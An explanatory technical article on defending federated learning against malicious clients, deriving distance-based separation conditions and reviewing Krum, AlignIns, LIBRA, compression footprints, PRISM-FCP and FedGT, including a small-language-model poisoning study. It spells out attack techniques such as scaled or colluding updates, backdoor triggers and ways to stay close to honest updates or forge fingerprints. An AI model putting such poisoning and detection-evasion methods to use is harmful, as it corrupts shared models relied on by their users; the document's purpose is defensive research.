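# Telling malicious client updates from honest ones in federated learning: distance tests and their separation guarantees

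## How clients train a shared model and what a malicious client can send

Federated learning is a method of training one machine-learning model on data that stays with the people or organisations who hold it. A central server coordinates the participants, called clients, which may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the resulting numbers. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, because the text people type is useful for training a model to predict the next word but includes private information such as passwords.

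The server receives vectors from the clients but cannot see the data behind them. A client that made up its numbers can send a vector with the right number of entries, just as a client that trained properly does. The server can still compare the vectors with one another, most obviously by distance. Honest clients work on the same model, so their vectors should be close together, and a false vector should be farther away. Whether this works depends on how widely the honest vectors scatter and how far the false ones are from them.

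### One round of federated averaging

The standard algorithm is federated averaging, or FedAvg. In each round, the server sends the current model, a vector of parameters w, to a random fraction of the clients. Each selected client starts from w and makes several passes over its own data with stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters a little at a time to reduce the error on small batches of examples. The client then sends its new parameters to the server. The server averages the parameters it receives, weighting each client by its share of the training examples, and uses the average as the model for the next round.

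In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018), clients send the change in parameters instead of the new values. Since the server knows w, it can compute either from the other, and "update" can mean either.

Averaging works better when clients start from the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition models on separate sets of 600 images and averaged each pair. The average was bad when the two models had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it had a lower error on the full training set than either model alone. A common start also helps when measuring distances between updates, because the differences then come from what the clients did in that round and not from where each began.

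Suppose three clients have equal amounts of data and the model has two parameters. Two honest clients send the updates (1.0, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.4), whose average is (0.9, 0.3). The third client is malicious and wants the server's average to be (−5, 5). It multiplies that target by three, subtracts the two honest updates and sends the result, (−16.8, 14.4). The three updates add up to (−15, 15), so the server's average is (−5, 5).

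Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that if the server combines the clients' vectors by any weighted sum with non-zero weights, a single malicious client can make the result equal any vector it chooses. Adding more clients does not prevent this, since the attacker can multiply its vector by a larger number. An attacker that cannot see the honest updates has less precise control over the result, but can still move it far. For example, a third client that blindly sends (−300, 300) still moves the average to about (−99, 100). The server could undo the damage by giving the false vector a weight of zero, as Blanchard and colleagues remark, but it would have to know which vector is false.

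Most federated software nevertheless offers plain averaging. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) listed 14 platforms from industry and academia and found that only three had an aggregation rule designed to resist malicious clients.

### What the attackers may know and do

A false vector like (−16.8, 14.4) is easy to spot because it is about 22 units long, while the honest ones are about 1. A useful guarantee must also cover more careful attackers, so the literature assumes they have broad powers. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) assumes that malicious machines may send arbitrary messages, know the whole system and the learning algorithm, and collude. Blanchard and colleagues also let them see the honest vectors and the server's rule for combining them. Both papers call such participants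 Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for components that fail in arbitrary ways. Collusion adds to the attackers' powers because one malicious client can send a vector solely to make another's look central.

The server compares vectors from K clients, of which B are malicious and K_b = K − B are honest. The usual condition is that the malicious clients are a minority. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) gives B < K/2 as the best tolerance that any rule can reach. This is because, if half of the clients were malicious and each correctly computed an update on invented data, the server would receive two groups of vectors of equal size, each consistent within itself, and could not tell from the vectors which group was honest.

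Some defences are designed to work without an honest majority. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) describes one meant to converge even when malicious clients equal or outnumber honest ones. It also discusses FLTrust, an earlier defence in which the server computes a reference update from its own small clean dataset, independently of the clients, and trusts each client according to how well its update aligns with that reference.

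Malicious clients must be a minority in each comparison, and being a minority in the population does not guarantee this. If 10 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws ten at random each round, five or more of the ten will be malicious about once in 1,500 rounds, so a long training run can include such rounds.

Chen and colleagues think that much of the literature assumes unrealistically powerful attackers. Many attacks need to control 20–50% of the clients to stay effective, and breaking into that many devices is expensive. They propose assuming 1–10% instead. They also doubt that attackers can use the honest updates of the current round, because a malicious client that waits for the slowest honest one risks missing the deadline for its own upload. Random selection weakens attackers further. They calculate that if ten of 100 clients are drawn per round, an attacker would have to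 control roughly 70 of the 100 to get at least four of the ten places 99% of the time. A given client's chance of being selected in five successive rounds is one in 100,000.

These are good reasons not to read worst-case results as forecasts, but weaker reasons to leave the worst case out of a proof, because a guarantee that holds against an informed attacker also holds against an uninformed one.

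### Wrecking the model or planting a backdoor

Some attackers want to degrade the whole model until it is useless. Chen and colleagues call this a Byzantine attack, a narrower use of the word than the one above. The US standards institute NIST (2025) calls it availability poisoning in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Other attackers want the model to work normally except on inputs they choose. In a backdoor attack, the malicious updates teach the model to misclassify any input that contains a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. A targeted attack uses no trigger and aims at a few particular inputs.

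Bhagoji and colleagues showed that one malicious client among ten could carry out a targeted attack on an image classifier trained on pictures of clothing. The malicious client trained its copy of the model to label one particular sandal as a sneaker, then multiplied its update by ten so that averaging would not dilute it. After the third round, the shared model was highly confident in the wrong label, yet its accuracy on the validation images still rose to a good level.

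A server that monitors only overall accuracy would detect a wrecked model but miss the misclassified sandal. According to NIST, attacks that degrade the whole model usually require control of a large share of the clients, while most backdoors fade if the compromised clients do not take part regularly. Backdoors are harder for a distance test to detect, because a change that affects only a few inputs need not be a large change in the update vector. Bhagoji and colleagues' first attack left statistical traces in its updates, so they added terms to the malicious client's objective to suppress them. A distance test therefore also has to deal with attackers who keep their updates close to those of honest clients.

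### Why honest updates differ

Honest clients never all send the same vector, so the server cannot identify them by grouping identical vectors and discarding the rest.

Each client computes its update from finitely many examples, and another draw of examples from the same source would have given a slightly different vector. Yin and colleagues put the size of this sampling noise at about 1/√n for a client with n data points, so a client needs four times the data to halve the noise.

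The clients' data also come from different sources. People type differently, and hospitals see different patients. These differences are called heterogeneity. McMahan and colleagues treat them as a defining feature of federated learning and allow that the error on one client's data may be an arbitrarily bad estimate of the error on all clients' data. More examples do not remove heterogeneity, because a children's hospital's records still describe children, however many it has.

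Finally, clients stop training at different points, so even two clients with identical data send different vectors. Each client makes only a few passes over its data, and slow devices stop earlier than fast ones. Chen and colleagues describe clients with little computing power that submit under-trained updates to meet the deadline.

### The separation margin

*Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (Lari, Arablouei and Werner, 2026) gives a formula that includes the size of the honest scatter. The formula concerns a different vector from the one that clients send during training. After training, each client runs its model on held-out examples, records the size of every prediction error, sorts the errors into a fixed set of bins and submits the fraction in each bin. The server compares these histograms to discard false ones before it uses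 the clients' error summaries to attach an uncertainty range to the model's predictions.

The argument needs two reference points. Let p be the honest reference point, which for Lari and colleagues is the histogram that every honest client would submit if it had unlimited data and the ideal model. Let q be a reference point for the attackers, around which their submissions lie. Then define:

- the centre distance Δ = ‖q − p‖, the ordinary straight-line distance between the two reference points;
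- the honest radius r_b, a bound on how far any honest client's vector lies from p;
- the attacker radius r_a, a bound on how far any malicious client's vector lies from q;
- the separation margin γ = Δ − r_a − r_b.

The claim is that every malicious vector lies at least γ away from every honest one. To see why, take a malicious vector v_j and an honest vector v_k and walk from q to p by way of both. By the triangle inequality, a detour is never shorter than the direct route:

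Δ = ‖q − p‖ ≤ ‖q − v_j‖ + ‖v_j − v_k‖ + ‖v_k − p‖ ≤ r_a + ‖v_j − v_k‖ + r_b.

Subtract r_a and r_b from both ends and what remains is ‖v_j − v_k‖ ≥ Δ − r_a − r_b = γ.

For example, if p is at (0, 0) and q is at (6, 8), then Δ = 10, and with r_b = 2 and r_a = 3 we get γ = 5. An honest client and a malicious one are closest when each is as far towards the other group as its radius allows, which puts the honest client at (1.2, 1.6) and the malicious one at (4.2, 5.6). These points differ by (3, 4), so they are exactly 5 apart. Two honest clients can be at most 2r_b = 4 apart, so in this example each honest client is closer to every other honest client than to any attacker.

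If the honest radius grows to 4, this no longer holds. The margin is still positive, at 3, but two honest clients can now be 8 apart, and the nearest neighbour of one of them may be an attacker. A positive γ therefore guarantees a gap between the groups, but not that the server can find it, especially as the server knows neither p nor q. Lari and colleagues need a stronger condition to prove that their distance scores pick out the right clients. If r_b grows past 7, γ is negative and the inequality no longer guarantees a gap, though the groups may still happen to lie apart.

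The triangle inequality holds for any vectors, including raw parameter updates. But the formula Lari and colleagues give for r_b, based on the number of examples and the training error, applies only to histograms of prediction errors. It also assumes that honest clients would all share one reference histogram if training were perfect, which ignores heterogeneity. Getting the same guarantee for parameter updates requires another bound on the honest radius.

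The other is that the condition on r_a restricts the attackers, while the threat model above did not. In some attacks the restriction is harmless. If every malicious client reports errors of zero, all their histograms have everything in the first bin, so r_a = 0. With three bins and an honest reference of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the attackers sit at (1, 0, 0) and Δ is about 0.62, which leaves plenty of room for honest scatter. But attackers who know the rule can make Δ small by choosing a q close to p, or make r_a large by scattering their submissions. Better training and more data shrink r_b but give the server no control over Δ or r_a.

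### Naming the attackers or limiting the harm

Papers in the field roughly divide defences into those that identify malicious clients and those that only aim to produce a good model despite them. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) separates detection-based defences from prevention-based ones, and *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) lists robust aggregation separately from the detection and filtering of clients. Robust aggregation combines the updates so that a minority of malicious ones can move the result only by a bounded amount. *FLARE* (2025) notes that it often does this without identifying where the bad updates came from.

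The three clients from earlier sent the updates (1.0, 0.2), (0.8, 0.4) and (−16.8, 14.4). Suppose the server replaces the average with the coordinate-wise median, which takes the middle value of each coordinate separately and is one of the rules that Yin and colleagues analyse. The result is (0.8, 0.4), close to the honest average of (0.9, 0.3). The attack fails even though the server has not identified any client as malicious.

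Identifying the attackers is harder than limiting the harm they do. The ideal is exact filtering, which removes every malicious client and no honest one. It lets the server bar the attackers from later rounds and use everything the honest clients sent. If the attempt fails, the server may remove an honest client whose data are merely unusual and lose the only examples of their kind. The two goals can overlap in practice. NIST observes that most robust aggregation rules themselves try to identify and exclude malicious updates, and that motivated attackers can get past them. The separation margin γ concerns identification. A bound on the harm can still hold when γ is negative, because an attacker who is hard to tell from an honest client may also be unable to change the result very much.

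## Choosing what to compare

The margin γ depends on which vectors the server compares. It can compare the raw updates or a summary of each client, such as the direction of its update or its model's outputs on some test inputs. Each choice changes the distance between the two groups' centres and the radius of each group. If variation among honest clients hides the attack under one choice, a better score computed from the same distances can do little to reveal it.

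### Full parameter vectors

The obvious choice is the whole update, with one entry per model parameter. It leaves nothing out, but noise in every parameter adds to the distance. Suppose the model has a million parameters (d = 10⁶) and each entry of an honest update varies independently around the honest reference point with a standard deviation of 0.001. An honest update then lies about 0.001 × √d = 1 from the reference point, and two honest updates lie about √2 ≈ 1.414 apart.

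If a malicious client adds a shift of length 0.1 to an otherwise honest update, its distance from an honest one becomes √(2 + 0.1²) ≈ 1.418, an increase of 0.25%. The squared lengths add because, in so many dimensions, the noise is almost perpendicular to any fixed shift. An honest client with 0.5% more noise than the others would be just as far away, and having 1% fewer training examples is enough to cause that much extra noise.

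The server could detect the shift if every honest client had exactly the same amount of noise, because distances between honest clients would then vary by only about 0.07%. But the amount of noise varies between real clients, and differences of half a percent are common.

Both radii are about 1 and the distance between the centres is 0.1, so the margin γ is about −1.9. The attack is still large along the direction of the shift, where honest updates have a standard deviation of only 0.001 and the malicious one is 100 standard deviations from their centre. If the server compared only that coordinate and allowed each group a radius of five standard deviations, the margin would be 0.1 − 0.005 − 0.005 = 0.09. The damage also accumulates in that direction. If 20 of 100 clients send the same shift, the average moves by 0.02, while the noise left in the average there is about 0.0001.

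The server does not know the direction of the shift, and guessing does not help, because the shift along a random direction is typically about 0.1/√d = 0.0001, while the noise is 0.001. The alternatives to comparing full vectors are attempts to find quantities that attacks change more than honest training does.

### Directions and signs

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2025) presents AlignIns, a backdoor detection method that reduces each update to two numbers. A backdoor attacker also trains on the normal task, so its updates are about as long as honest ones. Xu and colleagues therefore look for differences in the updates' direction.

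The first number is the cosine of the angle between the client's update and the parameter vector of the current shared model. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For the second, the server finds the majority sign of each parameter across all the updates. It then takes the 30% of a client's entries with the largest absolute values and computes the fraction whose signs agree with the majority. The server removes any client that lies more than one standard deviation from the median on either number. It shortens any remaining update that exceeds the median length, then averages all the remaining updates.

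The guarantee for AlignIns is a bound on harm. If B < K/(3 + ε) for some positive ε, and at least K − 2B clients survive the filter, then the squared distance between the server's result and the honest average is at most

(1 + B/(K − 2B)) × [(2/ε + 1)(2ν + ζ) + 8c²],

where ν measures the noise in honest gradients, ζ measures the differences between clients' data, and c is the median length used for shortening. (There is also a condition on the clients' learning rate.) Neither the cosine nor the sign agreement appears in the bound, so it gives no reason to prefer these two numbers to others. It is also loose. The term 8c² alone permits an error of about 2.8c, while the average of honest updates of length c is at most c long. A server that ignored every client and left the model unchanged would do better than that.

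The evidence for AlignIns is therefore experimental. Xu and colleagues trained an image classifier with 20 clients, four of them malicious, and measured how often the final model gave triggered images the attacker's label. When all clients had similar data, this rate averaged 2.2% over three attacks with AlignIns, compared with 61.7% for plain averaging of the updates and 2.1% for an ideal server that removed exactly the malicious clients. Using either of AlignIns's two measures alone worked nearly as well.

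The results were different when each client had its own mix of classes. Against a simple backdoor, the attack still worked 78% of the time with the cosine test alone and 94% with the sign test alone. Using both tests lowered the rate to 47%, and shortening the long updates lowered it to 1.7%. So the two directional tests did not keep the backdoor out, and much of the reduction came from limiting update length. These figures measure the attack's success on the final model, not which clients the server removed, so even a very low rate is not evidence that the server removed exactly the malicious clients.

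### What the client's model outputs

Models with quite different parameters can behave alike, and a small difference in parameters can change behavior on the inputs that matter. In *LIBRA*, Tijani, Jiang and Liu (2026) therefore compare the outputs of the clients' models. For a classifier with C classes, each client starts with ten random inputs per class and adjusts them to maximize its own model's score for that class. It then records the model's scores for all C classes on each input, before they are converted to probabilities, and averages them over the ten inputs for each class. This gives a C × C table, which the researchers call a fingerprint. With ten classes, the table has 100 entries, while the largest model they tested has 4.9 million parameters.

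The server feeds the fingerprints into existing selection rules such as Krum, which favours clients that lie close to their nearest neighbours. Tijani and colleagues prove that selection admits only honest clients if every malicious vector is sufficiently farther from the honest ones than the honest ones are from each other. When the server selects one of ten clients, two of them malicious, the guarantee requires the smallest distance between a malicious and an honest vector to be about 10% greater than the largest distance between two honest vectors. When it selects three, the required difference is 16%. (They call this percentage γ, but it is different from the separation margin γ.) Since two honest vectors are at most 2r_b apart, a separation margin above about 2.2r_b is enough when the server selects one client.

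The proof applies to any vectors, including full updates. In the million-parameter example, the malicious client is only 0.25% farther away, so the condition fails. The proof does not establish whether fingerprints meet the condition for a given attack, which has to be tested experimentally.

To test this, Tijani and colleagues scored the same set of updates in several ways while malicious clients planted a backdoor triggered by nine pixels. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious client ranks as more distant than a randomly chosen honest one, so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Fingerprints scored between 0.988 and 1.000, and full updates between 0.993 and 1.000. A random projection of the update down to ten numbers did worse than the fingerprint in every setting, by 0.017 to 0.285. (It was also ten times smaller, so the comparison is not quite fair.)

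The fingerprint thus kept the information in the full update while using far fewer numbers. Full updates were already enough to detect this attack almost perfectly, so the experiment could not show whether fingerprints can detect attacks that full updates miss. The experiment also did not test the effect of heterogeneity, because all the clients had data from the same distribution.

A bigger weakness is that each client computes its own fingerprint. A malicious client can send a poisoned update with the fingerprint of an honest model, and Tijani and colleagues leave such forgeries to future work. The server could compute the fingerprints itself, since it receives every update, but it would then have to read the parameters, which the method is meant to avoid. Even that would not stop an attacker who trains with the fingerprint in mind, because a map from 4.9 million parameters to 100 numbers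 leaves millions of directions in which the update can change with almost no effect on the fingerprint. Honest clients also spend between 78% and 217% of a normal round's training time on adjusting the inputs.

### How an update compresses

In *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*, Shome and Eiers (2026) have the server compute the summaries so that clients cannot forge them. Clients often compress their updates to save bandwidth, and lossy compression discards some detail. The amount discarded depends on the pattern of values in the update, which may differ between an update built by an attack formula and one produced by training.

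The server first rescales every parameter by the median and spread of the clients' values. It then compresses and decompresses each update and records five numbers:

- the size of the error relative to the update;
- the cosine between the update before and after;
- the mean squared error;
- the change in the share of entries close to zero;
- the ratio of the original size to the compressed size.

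These five numbers are the compression footprint. Clients whose footprints lie far from the majority get less weight in a coordinate-wise median.

Shome and Eiers give a condition for separation that closely resembles the separation margin. Suppose an honest footprint lies within a radius R_H of the honest centre with probability at least 1 − g_H, and a malicious one lies within R_A of the malicious centre with probability at least 1 − g_A. If the distance between the centres exceeds R_H + R_A, then by the triangle inequality a random honest footprint and a random malicious one are separated with probability at least 1 − g_H − g_A.

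That is the condition γ > 0 with an allowance for failure. If each client has a 5% chance of falling outside its radius, the guarantee for one pair is 90%. For all 25 clients in Shome and Eiers's experiments at once, the chances of failure add up to 125%, so this reasoning gives no guarantee. They also assume the radii rather than deriving them from the amount of data or the quality of training, so a server cannot use the condition to check in advance whether its own clients will separate.

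Nine of the 25 clients were malicious, and in one experiment they used an attack that keeps every entry of the update within a plausible range. After rescaling, the average honest and malicious footprints differed by 21.5 units in the change in near-zero entries, and by 4 to 10 units in each of the other four numbers. For an attack that reverses the honest direction, over half the separation came from the mean squared error and only 7% from near-zero entries. A server that compared only the change in near-zero entries, the most revealing number for the first attack, would have had little evidence of the second.

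Honest clients also scatter more in these five numbers when their data differ. Shome and Eiers gave clients increasingly different mixes of classes and tested an attack designed to stay close to honest updates. Their measure of separation fell from about 7.0 to 4.0, and the attackers' total weight rose from 0.28% to 1.21%, still far below the 36% that the nine attackers among 25 clients would have in a plain average. They also tested an attacker who knew the defence but could adjust only the strength of a fixed attack, not its shape. They did not study backdoors.

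### Histograms of prediction errors

The histograms behind the margin formula of Lari and colleagues are part of conformal prediction, the method that produces the uncertainty ranges. Suppose a model predicts how many days patients will stay in hospital. To get a 90% range, the method runs the model on 99 held-out patients, sorts the errors by size and takes the 90th smallest (with N patients, the one at position 0.9 × (N + 1), rounded up). If that error is three days, a prediction of ten days becomes a range of seven to 13. The range will contain the true value at least 90% of the time, however poor the model is, as long as the new patient is exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that their order carries no information.

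In the federated version, each client has its own held-out examples, and the server needs the 90% point of all clients' errors combined. Malicious clients can shift this point by reporting false errors. If they supply 20% of the errors and report them all as zero, the combined 90% point is the honest clients' 87.5% point, and the ranges are too narrow. If they report the largest possible error instead, the 90% point falls among their reports, and the ranges become uselessly wide.

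In *Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction*, Kang, Lin and colleagues (2024) proposed Rob-FCP, which uses histograms of the errors to find and exclude malicious clients. Histograms worked better than the other summaries they tried, including fitted bell curves and cluster centres. PRISM-FCP, by Lari and colleagues, uses the same kind of histogram and adds protection during training.

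To make the histograms comparable, Lari and colleagues divide every error by a common maximum, set at 1.1 times the largest error in a trial run, and sort the results into bins between 0 and 1. The maximum affects the margin. If it is too large, nearly all errors land in the first few bins and honest and false histograms look alike. If it is too small, many different errors pile up in the last bin. A malicious client in the trial run can make the maximum too large by reporting one enormous error, so Lari and colleagues suggest using a high percentile of the trial errors instead of the largest.

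A histogram with 30 bins has 30 entries however many parameters the model has, and its sampling noise shrinks as the client uses more held-out examples. Kang and colleagues give another reason why honest histograms lie close together. During training, clients take several steps on their own data and produce vectors with very many entries, so honest updates can differ a great deal, which makes malicious ones harder to detect. By the time clients compute their histograms, the shared model has converged, and the histograms record only how often it makes errors of each size. Two hospitals with different patients may send different updates during training and still measure similar errors from the finished model.

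Kang and colleagues use this argument to answer mimic attacks, in which malicious clients copy an honest client so that its data count for too much. If honest histograms are all similar, copying one changes little. Experiments support this observation, but the proof does not rely on it. Their bound on how often the ranges contain the true value includes the largest difference between any two honest clients' underlying histograms, and it weakens as that difference grows. The argument fits PRISM-FCP less well, because there each client computes errors with its own copy of the model, and the copies differ. Lari and colleagues note that poorly trained copies spread the honest histograms out.

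A client reports its histogram after training, and the server cannot infer from it what the client sent during training. A client that planted a backdoor can submit its true histogram, which will look normal because the held-out examples contain no trigger, and a client that trained honestly can lie about its errors afterwards. A wide margin between histograms therefore protects the uncertainty ranges but does not identify which clients sent false updates.

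### When the server sees only sums

All these comparisons need something from each client separately. Many federated systems avoid sending that to the server, because it can sometimes reconstruct training data from a single client's update. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the clients' updates, so if there is one sum over all clients, the server has nothing to compare.

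Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues (2025), in *FedGT*, borrow a solution from medical testing, where laboratories pool samples from several people and test the pools. They put clients into overlapping groups and run secure aggregation within each group. In their example, clients 1, 2 and 4 form one group and clients 2, 3 and 5 another. If exactly one client is malicious and both groups test positive, it must be client 2. If only the first group tests positive, it is client 1 or 4, and the server needs more groups to tell which.

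To test the groups, the server measures the accuracy of each group's model on a small dataset of its own. It also finds the direction in which the final layers of the group models differ most, and records each model's position along it. The server clusters the groups on these two numbers and labels the cluster with the highest average accuracy clean and the others contaminated. It then calculates how likely each client is to be malicious given all the results, assuming that each test is wrong 5% of the time.

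Overlap between groups reduces privacy somewhat, since the server can subtract one group's sum from another's. If the groups were {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2}, subtraction would reveal client 3's update. Xhemrishi and colleagues prove that the clients have the same privacy as in a secure sum over r clients, where r is the smallest number of clients left in any combination of the group sums. In the five-client example, r is 3, because each group has three clients and subtracting one group's sum from the other's leaves four.

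The method needs some groups without attackers. If every group contained one, correct tests would all be positive and the server would flag every client. The proposed test always declares the best cluster clean, so it would clear contaminated groups instead. The assumed attackers are also weaker than in the usual threat model. They have corrupted data from the start but follow the protocol during training, which Xhemrishi and colleagues consider realistic for small federations of banks or hospitals. In experiments with 15 and 30 clients, the researchers report that their method produced better models in multiple settings than Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that keeps several clients.

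Comparing sums by distance alone is harder, and Behfar and Mortier (2026), in *Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training*, provide a formula that shows why. They train several models side by side, each on updates from its own random selection of clients, and treat a growing distance between the models as a sign of an attack. Let a fraction p of the clients be malicious and add a shift b to their updates. Write V_h and V_m for the expected squared length of the noise in honest and malicious updates. If two models start from the same parameters and each averages n clients with step size η, the expected squared distance between them after one round is

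(2η²/n) × [p(1 − p)‖b‖² + pV_m + (1 − p)V_h].

Larger groups shrink the attack's contribution and the noise by the same factor n, so changing the group size does not make the attack stand out more on average. In the million-parameter example, both kinds of noise have V = 1. With a shift of length 0.1 and 10% of clients malicious, the first term is 0.0009, so the attack raises the expected squared distance by 0.09%. When clients were compared one by one, the attack raised it by 0.5%.

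The distance between the models can even fall below what it would be with no attack. This happens if the malicious clients all send the same vector, because V_m is then zero and the bracket drops from 1 to about 0.9. Behfar and Mortier acknowledge in their appendix that coordinated attackers can offset the effect in this way.

They tested the idea with 100 simulated clients and three copies of a small language model. In their comparison with other detectors, the AUC against backdoors was roughly 0.7 to 0.9. Attacks that shifted the model slowly over many rounds were the hardest to detect, with an AUC usually between 0.3 and 0.45, which is worse than guessing. Their system lets the server receive individual updates, although the distance between models can be computed from the sums alone. Under secure aggregation, the server would have to trace attackers as FedGT does, by using the record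 of which clients contributed to which model.

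## Scoring clients by distance and ranking attackers above honest clients

Once every client has sent a vector, the server can measure the distance between each pair of vectors, combine these distances into one score per client, and remove the B clients with the worst scores. This filtering is exact if every malicious client scores worse than every honest one, which depends on the radii and on which distances go into the score. For now, we take the radii, the centre distance and B as given, although in practice the server often has to estimate B.

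### Krum and Multi-Krum

The simplest score is the sum of squared distances from a client's update to all the others, and the server picks the client with the lowest total. Blanchard and colleagues showed that two colluding attackers are enough to defeat it. Suppose seven honest clients all send the number 0, two attackers send 100, and a third attacker sends 22.2, the average of the other nine. The third attacker's total is about 15,600, while each honest client's is about 20,500, so the server picks the attacker. The two attackers sending 100 can't be selected themselves, but they pull the average towards them, and the farther out they go, the farther the selected update is from the honest ones.

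The server could instead examine every group of K_b clients and trust the most compact one. With ten clients and three attackers there are 120 groups, but with 100 clients and 20 attackers there are more than 10²⁰.

Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum, named after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire. It is cheap to compute and ignores remote vectors:

1. Compute the squared distance between every pair of updates.
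2. For each client, add up the squared distances to its K − B − 2 closest neighbours. This sum is the client's score.
3. Use the update with the lowest score as the result of the round.

With ten clients and three attackers, the score covers five neighbours. In the example above, every honest client now scores 0 and the attacker at 22.2 scores about 2,470.

The proof for Krum requires K > 2B + 2. Any client's K − B − 2 closest neighbours then include at least one honest client, so Krum can select a malicious update only if that update is close to honest ones. The guarantee limits the harm from such a selection, provided that honest updates are not too noisy.

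Later versions of the score count one more neighbour, which matters when attackers are nearly half of the clients. With seven clients, three of them malicious, the original score covers two neighbours, so three attackers who send identical updates all score 0 and rank above any honest client whose neighbours differ from it. If the score covers three neighbours, each attacker's score includes its distance to at least one honest client. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* makes this change and proves that the rule then tolerates any B < K/2. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) uses the same count.

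Krum discards all but one of the honest updates, so it loses the benefit of averaging out their noise. Multi-Krum averages m updates instead. Blanchard and colleagues select them one at a time by running Krum, removing the update it selects, and running it again on the rest. They also suggested computing the scores once and averaging the m updates with the lowest scores, but left open whether this was safe. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave what they describe as the first proof that this simpler method is safe for any m up to K − B.

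Averaging helped in experiments by Lari and colleagues. When attackers added random noise to their updates, the model trained with Multi-Krum had a mean squared error 41% lower than the model trained with Krum. When 40 of 100 clients reversed and slightly enlarged their updates, the error was 56% lower.

### Nearest or farthest neighbours

If m = K − B, Multi-Krum discards exactly B clients and so becomes a filter. Rob-FCP, the method of Kang and colleagues, does nearly the same with histograms of prediction errors, using plain distances where Krum squares them:

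1. Compute the distance between every pair of histograms.
2. Give each client the mean distance to its K_b − 1 nearest neighbours as its score.
3. Keep the K_b clients with the lowest scores.

The score uses K_b − 1 distances because an honest client has exactly that many honest peers. If they are all close to it, its score is low whatever the attackers do. A malicious client has only B − 1 malicious peers, so with an honest majority its score must include some distances to honest clients.

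PRISM-FCP replaces the second step with the sum of the distances to the K_b − 1 *farthest* clients. Lari and colleagues say they follow Rob-FCP. As they point out, using a sum instead of a mean changes only the scale, but the two papers define opposite sets of neighbours. With ten clients and three attackers, Rob-FCP's score uses the six smallest of a client's nine distances and PRISM-FCP's uses the six largest, so they share only three. Lari and colleagues mention that "standard implementations" average the farthest distances, so the change may have come from code rather than from the paper by Kang and colleagues. Either way, the exact-filtering theorem for PRISM-FCP does not cover Rob-FCP as its paper defines it.

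In experiments with 100 clients and a known count of 20 attackers, PRISM-FCP used the farthest-neighbour score to remove all 20 attackers and no honest clients under each of three attacks on the histograms. The attackers reported errors of zero, reported very large errors, or added noise to their true errors. The noise attack was harder to detect when the noise was small.

When the server does not know B, PRISM-FCP instead scores each client by the distance between its histogram and the coordinate-wise median of all the histograms.

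### Conditions for a correct ranking

When honest vectors lie within r_b of p and malicious ones within r_a of q, the triangle inequality implies that two honest clients are at most 2r_b apart. It also implies that a malicious client is at least γ and at most Δ + r_a + r_b from any honest one.

Lari and colleagues use these limits to prove their condition for the farthest-neighbour score. The first case is a malicious client, which is at least γ away from each of the K_b honest clients. Its K_b − 1 largest distances add up to at least as much as its distances to any K_b − 1 honest clients, so its score is at least (K_b − 1)γ.

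Now take an honest client. At most B of its K_b − 1 farthest neighbours are malicious, and each of those is at most Δ + r_a + r_b away. The others are honest and at most 2r_b away. Its score is therefore at most B(Δ + r_a + r_b) + (K_b − 1 − B)2r_b. Every malicious client ranks above every honest one if the lowest possible malicious score exceeds the highest possible honest score:

(K_b − 1)γ > B(Δ + r_a + r_b) + (K_b − 1 − B)2r_b.

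The theorem also assumes B < K_b − 1. For histograms, the two radii are bounds that hold with high probability. If the honest bound fails with probability at most δ and the attackers' bound with probability at most δ_a, filtering is exact with probability at least 1 − δ − δ_a. The ranking argument, like γ, also applies to parameter updates if the radii come from another source.

We derived the following conditions for nearest neighbours, linking and the median by similar steps, so that the rules can be compared. They do not come from the papers.

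For the **nearest-neighbour score**, an honest client has K_b − 1 honest companions within 2r_b, so its K_b − 1 smallest distances add up to at most 2(K_b − 1)r_b. A malicious client's K_b − 1 nearest neighbours include at most B − 1 other attackers, which may be at distance zero. At least K_b − B of them are honest and at least γ away. (Using sums here instead of means does not affect the ranking.) Filtering is exact if

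(K_b − B)γ > 2(K_b − 1)r_b.

**Linking** groups the clients without scoring them. The server links every pair of clients no more than 2r_b apart and keeps the largest connected group. All honest clients are linked to one another. If γ > 2r_b, no attacker is linked to any of them, so the honest majority forms the largest group. The server does not need to know B, but it needs a cut-off between 2r_b and γ. A lower cut-off may split the honest group, and a higher one can let attackers join it.

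Filtering by **distance to the median** requires a bound on how far attackers can move the median from p. In each coordinate, at least K/2 of the values are on the same side of p as the median and at least as far from p. At most B of these are malicious, so at least K/2 − B honest clients deviate from p by at least as much as the median does in that coordinate. Summing the squared deviations over all coordinates shows that the median lies within s = r_b√(K_b/(K/2 − B)) of p. Honest clients are then at most r_b + s from the median and attackers at least Δ − r_a − s, so filtering is exact if γ > 2s.

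The conditions are easier to compare after solving each for the centre distance Δ:

| Rule | Condition for exact filtering | K = 10, B = 3 | K = 10, B = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farthest K_b − 1 | (K_b − 1)γ > B(Δ + r_a + r_b) + (K_b − 1 − B)2r_b | Δ > 3r_a + 5r_b | Δ > 9r_a + 11r_b |
| Nearest K_b − 1 | (K_b − B)γ > 2(K_b − 1)r_b | Δ > r_a + 4r_b | Δ > r_a + 6r_b |
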